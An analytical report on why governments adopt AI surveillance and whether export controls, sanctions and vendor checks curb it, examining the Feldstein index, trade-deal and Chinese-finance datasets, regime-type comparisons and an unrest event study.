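# Why governments adopt AI surveillance, and whether export controls, sanctions and vendor checks can stop it

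## What state AI surveillance is and how its spread is counted

State AI surveillance is a government's use of software that recognises faces, vehicles, behaviour or online speech to monitor people at scale. It ranges from a face-matching program on a police server to a national camera network with its own command centres. Governments of every political type have it. Steven Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which he keeps at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, documented such systems in at least 97 of 179 countries.

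Many of these governments buy from foreign firms. Chinese firms, especially the telecommunications company Huawei, supply the most countries, but American, French, German, Israeli and Japanese firms sell too. Because so much of the equipment is imported, some governments have tried to slow its spread by restricting the sellers. Feldstein notes in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that the United States requires export licences for some sensitive technologies and restricts investment in certain Chinese companies, partly because of abuses in Xinjiang, the region where China has used these tools against its Uyghur minority.

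To judge whether export controls, sanctions and vendor checks work, we need to separate three questions: whether a government buys a surveillance system, who sells it, and how the government uses it. A ban on one supplier may lead the government to buy just as many cameras from another. A court in the buying country may stop the police from scanning faces at protests but leave the cameras in place. "Adoption" here means that a government acquires a working surveillance system, regardless of who sold it or how it is later used.

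### Four kinds of system

Feldstein sorts the systems into four types. The most common is facial recognition, which he found in 78 countries in 2022. The software makes a biometric map of a face from live or stored footage and searches a database of images for a match. With ordinary closed-circuit television, a human operator has to identify people and can watch only a limited number of screens.

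A safe city system, which vendors also sell as a "smart city", is a package of networked cameras, recognition software and a police command centre. Feldstein counted safe city systems in 64 countries. Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems in Nairobi and connected them to a command centre that supports more than 9,000 police officers in 195 stations.

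Smart policing (69 countries) means feeding police data into an algorithm that directs patrols or picks out suspects. PredPol, an American program, uses two to five years of a city's crime records, updated daily, to mark small boxes on a map where it predicts the next offences. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang pools camera footage, checkpoint scans, and health, banking and legal records, and flags people whom security forces then detain for questioning.

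The fourth type, social media monitoring, uses algorithms to scan millions of online communications. Feldstein found it in 38 countries. The first edition of the index, in Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), covered only the other three types.

These figures overlap because a safe city usually includes facial recognition, so they can't meaningfully be added together. They also depend on what counts as AI surveillance. Feldstein leaves out passport gates at airports, cameras in private malls and hospitals, and general infrastructure such as cloud computing. He puts spyware, which breaks into a person's phone, and equipment that intercepts internet traffic in a separate category. Export rules do not always make the same distinction, and some of the best-known sanctions in this field targeted spyware makers.

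### From need to operation

A purchase begins with a real or perceived need, such as a police force wanting fewer robberies or a president wanting to watch the opposition. Vendors help shape these needs. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Feldstein describes, Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the company's video surveillance there. Uganda later agreed to buy a similar system for $126 million.

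The government then arranges finance, either from its own budget or through a tied loan, which it must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. Mauritius took long-term financing from the Chinese government on condition that it contract with Chinese firms, and then turned to Huawei to set up its safe city. The loan had therefore settled the supplier's nationality before any tender could. Where there is real competition, rival firms offer prices and designs in the tender.

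The winning company is usually an integrator, which combines other firms' products into one system and is responsible for all of it. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 article, University of Southern California political scientists Carter and Carter report that Huawei's smart city packages routinely include recognition and traffic software from Yitu, a smaller Chinese company. Component makers supply the integrator with cameras, chips, servers and software. The system is then installed, which requires poles, cables and an electricity supply. Operating it takes trained staff, maintenance and updates, and sometimes the vendor's own people. In Kampala, Ugandan police shared an office with Huawei engineers.

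Surveillance projects take time to build and put into use. Carter and Carter trace a small project in Kampala, where the city government was expecting surveillance equipment from China in 2014. In 2015, President Yoweri Museveni formally received a platform with 20 cameras at 10 points in the city. Huawei was close to finishing the work in September 2016. By 2018, the security services were using Huawei technology to track opposition figures, including the musician and politician Bobi Wine.

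Supply-side controls, meaning measures that act on the seller, its parts or its finance, each take hold at a particular point in this sequence:

| Control | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Investment restriction | Finance | Cuts a vendor off from some investors' money |
| Vendor due diligence | Tender, and again in operation | The seller checks the customer's likely use, and may refuse the sale or withdraw support |
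| Sanctions | Integrator | Forbid people and firms under the sanctioning country's law to deal with a named company |
| Entity List | Components | Makes a listed foreign organisation's suppliers obtain a licence before sending it US-controlled items |
| Export licence | Shipment, before installation | Gives a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer |
| Catch-all control | Shipment, before installation | Requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or is told, of a risky use |

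Export controls, sanctions and vendor checks don't remove a government's reasons for wanting surveillance. If its supplier can no longer get components, the government still has robberies or political opposition to worry about, and it may still have the money. It is hard to find out what governments do next because nobody keeps a register of surveillance purchases.

### Counting countries

Feldstein's index is the simplest of the three main datasets. For the 2019 edition, one full-time researcher and some volunteers reviewed news stories, public company documents, academic articles and campaign groups' reports on 176 countries, in English and other languages. They ranked international papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* first and major national media second, and counted blogs and other web articles only when several sources agreed. If they found the evidence credible,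 they listed the country as a user of AI surveillance and recorded the types of system and the companies involved. They listed 75 countries and excluded eight others, including Belarus, Hungary and Peru, because the evidence was anecdotal or circumstantial.

The central variable therefore records only whether a state uses AI surveillance. Feldstein chose a yes-or-no measure because he thought there was too little information to score how much surveillance each state carried out, and that any such score would introduce the researcher's bias. The choice is sensible, but it seriously limits the index's use for studying export controls. Switzerland, for which he lists a single supplier, and China each count as one adopter. An adopter's entry stays the same whether it doubles its cameras or is prevented from doing so.

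The two editions also do not form a time series. The total rose from 75 countries in 2019 to 97 in 2022, but the later search covered three more countries and a fourth type of technology, and it had three more years of press coverage to draw on. Feldstein warned in 2019 that it is nearly impossible to determine which systems are in use in a given year. The same caution applies to his comparison with Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom. Freedom House had found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of the 65 countries it studied in 2018, and a year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Some of that increase must be real, but some probably comes from a different team looking in more places, and there is no way to tell how much.

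### Counting deals

Four economists, including Beraja and Kao, set out to turn this snapshot into trade data in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (current version April 2025). They count surveillance AI deals, each a recorded cross-border sale. They began with the 1,300 citations in Feldstein's bibliography. A program collected the text of each source, and language software from Stanford University identified the exporting country, the importing country, the year, the company and whether the deal was for a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked the result. Only 313 of the 1,300 citations referred to an actual trade deal.

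So they also searched the website of every firm in Feldstein's report, and news about those firms. These 15,351 further sources brought the total to 1,377 deals. They then added 259 more using a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from Capital IQ, a commercial database of firms, in case Feldstein's focus on "surveillance states" had skewed the sample. The final dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China (250 deals) and the United States (215) were the largest sellers. Most of the analysis uses the 1,488 deals that involve the hundred largest economies.

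To see how many deals the software had overlooked, the team read all 206 Google-related sources it had rejected and found two real deals among them. This suggests that the software missed few deals in the documents the team collected, but the check could not detect sales that no document describes.

The dataset also includes sales between businesses, because Beraja and colleagues reason that many private buyers are government subcontractors or local intermediaries. One of their examples is the German company Bosch's sale of security equipment for the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge, which counts the same as Huawei's safe city in Laos. As a check, they repeat much of the work on smart city deals alone, where the buyer is explicitly a government, and find similar patterns. A bigger gap is that the team knows the value of only about 5 per cent of deals. Among those, the median Chinese contract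 was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million, but nobody knows whether the other 95 per cent are similar.

Publicity can also distort the count, because firms announce sales they are proud of and may keep quiet about those they expect to be criticized. Beraja and colleagues point out that companies do announce sales to governments with poor reputations, citing an American press release about Kuwait and a Chinese one about Saudi Arabia. They also rerun their comparisons without American exports, in case American firms were less willing to publicize such sales, and get similar results. These checks address part of the problem, but they would not help if a new export control made sellers more discreet, because published deals would then fall while actual sales continued.

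### Counting financed projects

The third source covers Chinese development finance. AidData, a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, reconstructs this financing from public records. *Banking on the Belt and Road*, by Malik, Parks and colleagues, describes 13,427 projects worth $843 billion in 165 countries. From this collection, Carter and Carter take 153 Huawei projects, worth roughly $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Unlike the trade dataset, AidData's collection gives values for projects, and it often shows how a project unfolded.

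These figures are a weaker guide to surveillance than they appear, because about 90 per cent of the money is in a category called communications, which mixes surveillance equipment with ordinary telephone and internet networks. Many of the 153 projects are not safe cities. The largest item, a $300 million supplier credit to Indonesia's state telephone company, makes up nearly a fifth of the total, while the median transfer was only $1.2 million. The breadth is defensible for Carter and Carter's purpose, which is to study how Huawei technology as a whole affects repression.

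AidData also coded contracts separately for only one Chinese technology firm, Huawei, so camera makers such as Hikvision and Dahua appear only if they were part of a Huawei project. The database covers projects with financial or in-kind support from the Chinese state, mostly in low- and middle-income countries, so it would normally leave out a system that a rich government paid for in cash. AidData has since extended the parent database to 2021 and 20,985 projects, according to the American broadcaster VOA, but the Huawei series that Carter and Carter analyse stops in 2017.

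### What escapes all three

Secrecy affects every count. Huawei's contract for the Mauritian safe city obliged the police and the national telecommunications company to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions. An Argentine campaigner cited by Feldstein complained that governments avoid publishing contract information about newly bought surveillance technology. Carter and Carter treat their estimates as a lower bound because a country that buys in secret is recorded as receiving nothing, which makes recipients and non-recipients look more alike than they are.

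The trade and finance data cover only cross-border deals, so they leave out domestic purchases, such as a Chinese police force buying from a Chinese company or an American force from an American one. Feldstein's index includes domestic supply, but only as part of a single yes-or-no entry for each country. The gap in the trade and finance data is a serious omission for assessing export controls, because a government that loses access to foreign suppliers can build its own systems.

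Upgrades are also hard to count. In November 2026 the Hong Kong police activated facial recognition across SmartView, a camera network that had been running since 2024, according to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. A dataset of sales might show nothing for that year, even though the police had become better able to identify people in the street. General-purpose language models make counting harder still. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that working state systems already use text classification, sentiment analysis and social network mapping, which such models now offer to anyone. A security agency that uses a chatbot to sort posts by political attitude has acquired a surveillance tool without buying anything a researcher would count as one.

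Counts can just as easily include systems that barely exist. Thailand's communications minister boasted to Somkiat Tangkitvanich, a technology expert, about a smart city in Phuket that would track tourists with wristbands, but Somkiat said it amounted to free Wi-Fi. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". Adoption means acquiring a working system, so a press release about a signed deal is only initial evidence of it.

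Estimates of how many countries have Huawei systems vary widely because they define a system differently, so they may all be right. Feldstein linked the company to AI surveillance in at least 50 countries in 2019. Huawei had reportedly claimed in 2018 that its smart city technology was in 90 countries, and Carter and Carter cite a figure of 700 cities in more than 100 countries for 2019. AidData's count of 64 countries covers a longer period and includes places that received only a telephone network or a training course.

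No newer count of purchases has replaced the old ones, and Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page still presents the 176-country version. The most recent worldwide assessment is *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, which the American security company Recorded Future issued in June 2026 to advise business travellers. It rates 193 countries on evidence from 2024 to 2026 and places 31 at high or very high risk. Each rating combines what a government can do, what it has done, and who oversees it, so adoption cannot be worked out from the rating. The "medium" group of 74, for example, contains 19 countries with advanced systems that they do not typically abuse and 55 with cruder tools that they often abuse. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’*, published in October 2026, collects examples of how states use the technology, including facial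 recognition at protests, but does not attempt a count either.

### What would show that a control had worked

Counting before and after a control is introduced does not show whether it worked, because the count without the control is unknown. Figures for spyware come close to such a comparison. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre put the number of countries with commercial spyware at 80 in 2023 and 100 in 2026, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Spyware Surge* (2026). This rise does not show that sanctions on spyware firms failed, since without them the number might have reached 120, or it might still have been 100. Other events also affect the count. The COVID-19 pandemic raised demand for surveillance products around the world, so any control introduced shortly before it would have seemed useless. A fall in the count would be just as hard to interpret.

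A useful test therefore needs a comparison group, meaning buyers or products that the control did not touch but that lived through the same years. Let T be the yearly number of new systems among the buyers exposed to the control and C the number among similar buyers who were not. The estimated effect is

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose that new systems rise from 10 to 12 a year in the countries exposed to the control and from 10 to 18 in the others. The estimated effect is 2 − 8 = −6, which means the control prevented about six systems a year even though adoption grew. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that adoption would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the control.

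That assumption is often doubtful, because suppliers do not choose customers at random. Countries that received Huawei projects were on average more populous, poorer and closer to China as aid recipients than countries that did not. Carter and Carter address this with a method called generalised synthetic control. They first model how the outcome changes over time in countries without a Huawei project. They then use each recipient's record before its first project to estimate how strongly it responds to those common changes. Finally, they project what would have happened in that recipient without Huawei and compare that with what did happen. They were measuring repression, but the same method would suit an export control, given enough years of data before and after it. The trade dataset ends in 2021, so it covers at most two years after any control adopted in 2019, and the Kampala project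 took more than two years to go from promise to documented use.

Beraja and colleagues compare trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products, which depends on many of the same factors, including wealth and distance. The customs codes they use have no category for AI, so they have to compare deals gathered from company announcements with official trade statistics. They therefore mostly measure whether two countries trade at all, though they get similar results when they use the number of deals. The yes-or-no measure would not detect a control that halved a supplier's sales to a country without ending them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study that looks for signs of AI assistance in official documents, may offer another kind of evidence. It suggests that these signs could help show whether export controls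 slow governments or only businesses. However, it measures AI use in general, and differences in language and publishing habits make countries hard to compare.

When a supplier is blocked or withdraws, a buyer may turn to another, and this replacement can distort even a well-designed comparison. Suppose a blacklisted camera maker loses five sales a year, and a rival that the researcher chose as the unaffected comparison gains the same five customers. The formula gives minus 10, although adoption has not changed. To avoid this error, researchers would need a yearly record of every working system each government acquires from foreign or domestic suppliers, with its date and approximate size.

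## Whether autocracies adopt it more than democracies

Autocracies were no more likely than democracies to use AI surveillance in Feldstein's 2019 index, even though the technology helps rulers watch their opponents. Feldstein found it in 51 per cent of liberal democracies, 41 per cent of electoral democracies, 41 per cent of electoral autocracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Electoral democracies hold fair elections but protect rights and the rule of law less well than liberal democracies. Electoral autocracies hold elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies do not let voters choose their leader. Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries will adopt the technology.

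Studies of trade and finance have since given conflicting answers. Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that regime type matters for American AI exports but not for Chinese ones. Carter and Carter found that it had no effect on Huawei's projects. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies import relatively more surveillance AI, especially from China. Part of the trouble is that each team measured something different:

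| Study | Outcome | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Feldstein | Whether a government has any system, from any foreign or domestic supplier | AI surveillance |
| Unver and Ertan | Whether a country imports from the United States or China | AI products, including surveillance and policing tools |
| Carter and Carter | How much Huawei commits to a country each year | Mostly communications equipment |
| Beraja and colleagues | Whether one country sells to another | Surveillance AI, compared with other advanced goods |

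Regime type is a weak predictor of whether a government buys AI surveillance, but a somewhat better predictor of which suppliers it buys from. Separating these two questions resolves much of the disagreement.

### Adoption rates by regime type

Feldstein's percentages come from small groups. His country table lists as adopters 20 of about 39 liberal democracies, 25 of about 61 electoral democracies, 20 of about 49 electoral autocracies and 10 of about 27 closed autocracies (the totals are inferred from his percentages). If he had found good evidence for four more closed autocracies, their rate would have been 52 per cent, slightly above that of the liberal democracies. The eight countries he left out for lack of evidence included Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan. Journalists and campaigners also find it hardest to obtain contracts in closed autocracies, so the true rate there is probably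 higher than 37 per cent.

The comparison also depends on how regimes are classified. Feldstein averaged three democracy ratings and called a country an electoral democracy if its average was at least 5 but less than 8 out of 10. This put Hong Kong, Morocco and Singapore in that group. Moving those three to the electoral autocracies would change the adoption rates from 41 per cent for both groups to 38 per cent for electoral democracies and 44 per cent for electoral autocracies.

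For his 2022 figures, Feldstein used regime labels from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that rates political systems with the help of thousands of country experts. By those labels, 52 of the 97 adopters were liberal or electoral democracies. *Democracy Report 2022* (Boese, Alizada and colleagues, 2022) counted 34 liberal democracies, 60 electoral autocracies and 30 closed autocracies in 2021. If V-Dem's countries are the same 179 that Feldstein checked, the remaining 55 were electoral democracies. On that assumption, 58 per cent of democracies (52 of 89) and 50 per cent of autocracies (45 of 90) had adopted AI surveillance.

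Feldstein also picked out 67 "swing states", which are weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. Of these, 44 (66 per cent) had AI surveillance, compared with 47 per cent of all other countries. This is weak evidence that governments in the middle are the most likely to adopt it, because Feldstein chose the group partly on his own judgement and the 2019 figures show no similar peak.

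Neither edition supports the idea that autocracies are more likely to have AI surveillance. However, both give raw rates, which don't account for liberal democracies being richer on average. An autocracy might be much keener to buy than a democracy with the same income, but the raw rates would not show this if most autocracies could not afford the equipment. The trade and finance studies try to correct for this by holding wealth and other factors constant.

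### Chinese and American customers

Unver and Ertan tested a common belief that authoritarian countries buy AI from China and democratic countries buy it from the United States. They used a multinomial logit, a statistical model for outcomes with more than two unordered categories, such as buying from China, from the United States, from both or from neither. The model estimates how each feature of a country, such as its regime type or income, changes the odds of one category compared with another. They applied it to three datasets, from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank.

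Researchers found that American and Chinese firms both sold to democracies and autocracies. Regime type helped predict American exports, although military spending and GDP per capita were among the strongest predictors. They found no robust pattern for Chinese exports. American firms sold to a smaller market of wealthy countries, while Chinese firms sold to countries of every regime type and a wide range of incomes.

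Feldstein's data suggest that China's customers are hard to predict because Chinese firms sell almost everywhere. His 2019 table lists Huawei, Hikvision or ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, as a supplier in 14 of the 20 liberal democracies with AI surveillance. Huawei's website advertised safe city projects in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. When almost every country is a customer, a record of only whether each one buys shows few differences that regime type could explain.

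Unver and Ertan report that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, which is hard to reconcile with the other data. Feldstein found Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, and Beraja and colleagues recorded Chinese sales to 83 countries and American sales to 57. The datasets may define surveillance products differently, but Unver and Ertan's finding needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

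Carter and Carter found that about 55 per cent of the money in Huawei's projects went to democracies and 45 per cent to autocracies. Indonesia, which they class as a democracy, received $391 million, more than any other country. Without Indonesia, they report, autocracies received nearly 70 per cent. These figures do not quite fit together, since taking $391 million out of the $1.6 billion total would raise the autocracies' share only to about 60 per cent. With either percentage, autocracies received more than democracies once Indonesia is excluded.

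Carter and Carter used a regression to test which country characteristics were associated with larger Huawei commitments in a given year. Autocracy is associated with Huawei transfers in a simple comparison, but the association disappears when they control for factors such as population, income per person, natural resources and Chinese aid. Costa Rica, one of the strongest democracies in Latin America, was the fourth-largest recipient.

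Most of these projects are telephone and internet networks, which a government needs whether or not it wants to monitor anyone, so we expect regime type to matter less for them than for facial recognition. Carter and Carter make the same distinction, contrasting their result with Beraja and colleagues' finding that Chinese sales of facial recognition go disproportionately to non-democracies.

### What "relatively more" means

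Beraja and colleagues compare surveillance AI with other advanced products across pairs of countries, one as a possible exporter and the other as a possible importer. Their model is

link = b0 + b1·A + b2·S + b3·(A × S) + controls + error.

"Link" is 1 if the exporter sells that product to the importer and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the importer is an autocracy or weak democracy and 0 if it is a mature democracy. S is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for any other product. The controls include the two countries' GDPs and the distance between them.

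For other advanced products, S is 0, so b1 alone gives the difference between the two groups of importers. Beraja and colleagues estimate it at −0.038. This means that, at the same GDP and distance, an autocracy or weak democracy is 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy a given product from a given country. For surveillance AI, S is 1, so the difference is b1 + b3:

−0.038 + 0.033 = −0.005.

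Autocracies and weak democracies are thus about half a percentage point less likely to have a surveillance AI link, which is close to no difference. With other sets of controls, they are 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points less likely. For smart city deals alone, the difference is zero.

When Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", they mean relative to those countries' imports of other advanced technology. These countries buy less of that other technology than mature democracies do, but they buy surveillance AI from about as many suppliers. There is better support for the narrower claim in the summary of the 2023 version, that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China.

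Even the relative claim depends on how we measure the gap, because surveillance AI links are much rarer than links in other products. Suppose a typical mature democracy buys an average advanced product from 41 of every 100 possible suppliers, and surveillance AI from 4. These numbers are invented, but they are roughly in line with the published estimates. Subtracting the two gaps, 3.8 and 0.5 percentage points, gives 37.2 and 3.5 for a comparable autocracy. The autocracy's shortfall is much smaller for surveillance AI in percentage points, but slightly larger as a proportion, at an eighth compared with about a tenth for other products. A regression that works in percentage points will tend to find smaller gaps for rare products, so the 0.033 difference between the gaps is weak evidence that autocracies have a special appetite for surveillance.

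### Regime type and the supplier

The results are clearer when Beraja and colleagues look at one exporter at a time. For Chinese exports, the same sum is

−0.004 + 0.222 = 0.218.

At a given GDP and distance from China, an autocracy or weak democracy is about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from Chinese firms. The estimate is imprecise, with an interaction coefficient of 0.222, a standard error of 0.103 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.42. Also controlling for legal system and religion hardly changes the estimate but widens the interval enough to include zero. For American exports, the corresponding difference is −0.018, and the interaction's standard error of 0.077 is far larger than the estimate.

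Beraja and colleagues also put China and the United States into a single regression, because a positive result for one exporter and a null result for the other do not prove that the two differ. Chinese surveillance AI exports tilt more towards autocracies and weak democracies than American ones do, with an estimated difference of 0.324 (standard error 0.103). This is the strongest evidence that regime type is related to the choice of supplier. The tilt seems specific to surveillance, since China's exports of other advanced products do not favour these countries.

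Most of China's lead in surveillance AI exports is unrelated to the importer's regime type. Across all importers, surveillance AI raises China's likelihood of a sale by 47 percentage points relative to other exporters and other products. Among autocracies and weak democracies alone, the figure is 52 points.

The average number of deals per country shows the same division between adoption and supplier. Among the hundred largest economies, according to Beraja and colleagues:

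| Average recorded deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies make more than twice as many deals to import surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies do, which would be surprising if autocratic government were the main reason for buying. Mature democracies are also richer. Their average logarithm of GDP is 25.9, compared with 24.8 for the other group, so the typical mature democracy has an economy about three times as large. A larger economy has more airports, police forces and companies to sell to, so wealth could account for the whole difference in the totals. But wealth can't easily explain why autocracies and weak democracies buy more from China in absolute terms. Chinese firms supply about 26 per cent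 of the recorded deals in those countries and 9 per cent in mature democracies.

The number of deals varies widely among mature democracies, with a standard deviation of 32.3, so a few very heavy importers pull up their average. The averages also exclude domestic purchases. Beraja and colleagues found that countries without AI investment of their own import more surveillance AI from China, so some of the apparent preference for Chinese products may be due to a lack of local ones.

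### Possible errors in the supplier result

If American firms conceal some of their sales to autocracies, the figures understate those sales and make China's tilt toward autocracies look more unusual than it is. If American firms had hidden half of their deals with autocracies and weak democracies, their true average there would be 1.6 per country instead of 0.8. That is still below their average of 2.4 in mature democracies, and below China's 2.2. Concealment would have to be very common to reverse the pattern, although a smaller amount could exaggerate it.

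Beraja and colleagues also describe their regime groups inconsistently. In one place they define autocracies and weak democracies as countries that score below 6 on the Polity scale, and mature democracies as those that score 7 or more, which leaves a country with a score of exactly 6 in neither group. Elsewhere they use "less than 7", which closes the gap. They also say that 36.7 per cent of the countries in their data are mature democracies, but the share in their table of averages is 48 per cent.

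The number of observations in the main regression may explain the second mismatch. A hundred countries make 9,900 exporter-importer pairs, which with 17 products would give 168,300 observations. The regression has 402,300, so it must include many countries outside the hundred largest economies, and a larger share of those smaller countries are probably autocracies or weak democracies. The table of averages and the regression therefore describe somewhat different sets of countries. The inconsistent cut-off is probably a wording error, but countries near the boundary could affect an estimate as imprecise as the one for China. Running the regression with both cut-offs would show whether they do.

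The period covered matters more. Unver and Ertan published in February 2022, before Feldstein's update, so their Carnegie data came from the 2019 edition. When Beraja and colleagues use only deals made by the end of 2017, their estimate for China falls from 0.222 to 0.166 (standard error 0.099) and is no longer clearly different from zero. The estimate for the United States becomes −0.230 (standard error 0.104), which means American firms in those years were markedly less likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. So for the earlier period the two teams roughly agree that regime type shaped American exports more clearly than Chinese ones. The stronger Chinese tilt in the full data may be a real change after 2017, or it may be visible only because the full data include more than twice as many deals.

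We also can't predict from regime type which supplier a particular government will choose. Feldstein found that most governments with ample resources deliberately avoid depending on one country or company. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build safe cities, bought facial recognition cameras from the Japanese company NEC and bought mass surveillance systems from BAE, a British arms manufacturer. Thai officials told him that they tried not to become too closely tied to any one foreign power. The 22-point difference for China is therefore about whether Chinese firms are among a country's suppliers, which may also include firms from elsewhere.

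### Why military spending predicts adoption

Feldstein found that military spending predicted adoption better than regime type did. Of the 50 countries that spent the most on their armed forces in 2018, 40 had AI surveillance, including all of the top 18. Of the other 126 countries in the index, 35 (28 per cent) had it. His explanation is that large military spenders tend to have stronger economies and more advanced technology, and face specific threats. Governments that already invest heavily in security will want the latest tools, whether they are worried about terrorism, migration or dissent.

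Total military spending mixes two different explanations, economic strength and fear of threats, because it equals a country's GDP multiplied by the share of GDP spent on the military. A country with a GDP of $2 trillion that spends 1.5 per cent has a budget of $30 billion. A country with a GDP of $50 billion, whose government feels much less secure and spends 5 per cent, has a budget of only $2.5 billion. The first country ranks far higher, even though the second spends more than three times as large a share of its GDP. Ranking countries by total spending therefore largely ranks them by the size of their economies.

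Country size alone could produce much of Feldstein's result. His index includes any country with at least one documented system, and a large country has more cities and police forces that might buy one and more journalists to report it. Such a country could easily appear in the index even if its national government had little interest in surveillance.

Military spending may also stand in for state capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes, run large organisations and complete complicated projects such as a camera network. In 2019, fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had AI surveillance. Feldstein thinks technological underdevelopment is the most likely reason, since the region has 18 of the 20 countries with the lowest internet use. A government there might want to watch its opponents but be unable to run the equipment.

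The ranking also has gaps, particularly for autocracies. Six of the ten closed autocracies that Feldstein lists as adopters, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, have no military spending rank in his table, so they fall outside the top 50 whatever they spend. Of the 20 liberal democracies with AI surveillance, 15 are in the top 50. Military spending therefore looks like a better predictor of adoption for democracies than for closed autocracies, but the difference may come from missing spending data.

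Some cases do suggest that threats matter. Oman ranked 30th in military spending and had AI surveillance, although it is neither a large country nor a leading economy. Unver and Ertan's result is somewhat more informative than a ranking, because both military spending and GDP per capita predicted American exports. But GDP per capita measures how rich people are on average, not the size of a country. India, for example, has a low income per person and the world's fourth-largest military budget. Unless a model also holds population or total GDP constant, the estimated effect of military spending can still include the effect of size.

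A better test would use military spending as a share of GDP and compare countries with similar populations and incomes. Feldstein suggests looking at internal security spending, which is closer to the purpose of most of these systems, since police forces and interior ministries usually run them.

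## Whether protest, crime and terrorism trigger purchases

To tell whether a particular threat prompts a government to buy surveillance AI, we need to compare the dates of purchases with the dates of protests, attacks and other crises. Military budgets change too slowly to show this. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years with more political unrest, though the result is of borderline statistical significance. Individual cases, including Uganda and France, suggest that crises tend to speed up or enlarge plans that governments already had.

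### The unrest study

Beraja and colleagues used an event study, a method that follows an outcome in the years before and after an event. Their outcome was whether a country made at least one deal to import surveillance AI from China in a given year. The model is

deal(j, t) = country(j) + year(t) + Σ b(k) × unrest(j, t − k) + error, for k = −2, 0, 1 and 2.

Here j is the importing country and t is the year. The year before the unrest is the baseline, so there is no b(−1). The coefficient b(0) measures how much more likely a deal is in the year of the unrest than in the baseline year. The coefficients b(1) and b(2) make the same comparison for one and two years after the unrest, and b(−2) for two years before it.

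The term country(j) is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each country, so the estimates come from comparing Pakistan in a turbulent year with Pakistan in a calmer one, rather than with Laos. The year fixed effect removes anything that affected every country at once, such as the general growth of Chinese exports.

The unrest figures come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports worldwide. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7.3-percentage-point higher chance of a Chinese deal that year (standard error 4.1). With controls for each country's time trend, total trade and GDP, the figure rose to 9.7 points (standard error 4.8). For safe city deals alone, the estimates range from 4.0 to 5.6 points.

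These would be large effects. The autocracies and weak democracies among the hundred largest economies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals over 14 years, so their chance of a deal in a typical year was at most about 16 per cent. An extra 7.3 percentage points would raise that chance by nearly half.

Beraja and colleagues also ran the test on other countries and products. The table gives the same-year coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

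| Imports | Basic model | Full controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance AI, to autocracies and weak democracies | 0.073 (0.041) | 0.097 (0.048) |
| Chinese safe city systems, to the same countries | 0.040 (0.023) | 0.056 (0.027) |
| Chinese surveillance AI, to mature democracies | −0.055 (0.049) | −0.071 (0.053) |
| US surveillance AI, to autocracies and weak democracies | 0.110 (0.152) | 0.236 (0.139) |
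| Other advanced Chinese goods, to autocracies and weak democracies | 0.023 (0.061) | 0.039 (0.065) |

They conclude that unrest raises demand specifically for Chinese surveillance AI, and only in autocracies and weak democracies. Chinese arms sales to these countries followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not, which makes it less likely that unrest just coincides with more Chinese business in general.

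### How far to trust the estimates

By convention, researchers treat an estimate as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The basic estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 15 points. The estimate with full controls is 2.0 times its standard error, with an interval from just above 0 to 19 points. When the team used the logarithm of the number of deals instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the estimate with full controls was 2.6 times its standard error, but that version used only 872 country-years, compared with 1,200 in the main one.

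The evidence for a contrast with mature democracies is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the main result. With full controls, the two groups differ by 16.8 points, and the standard error is about 7 if we treat the groups as independent.

The comparison with American exports is much weaker because the American estimate, though larger than the Chinese one, is so imprecise that the true figure could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5. Beraja and colleagues describe the American figure only as exports from the United States, so it may also be in different units. They say they have too little data to run the test for any exporter other than China and the United States, and the American data look too thin as well. The estimate for other advanced goods is close to zero, but its confidence interval includes 9.7 points. So the study doesn't rule out that unrest also raises imports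 of American surveillance AI or of other Chinese technology.

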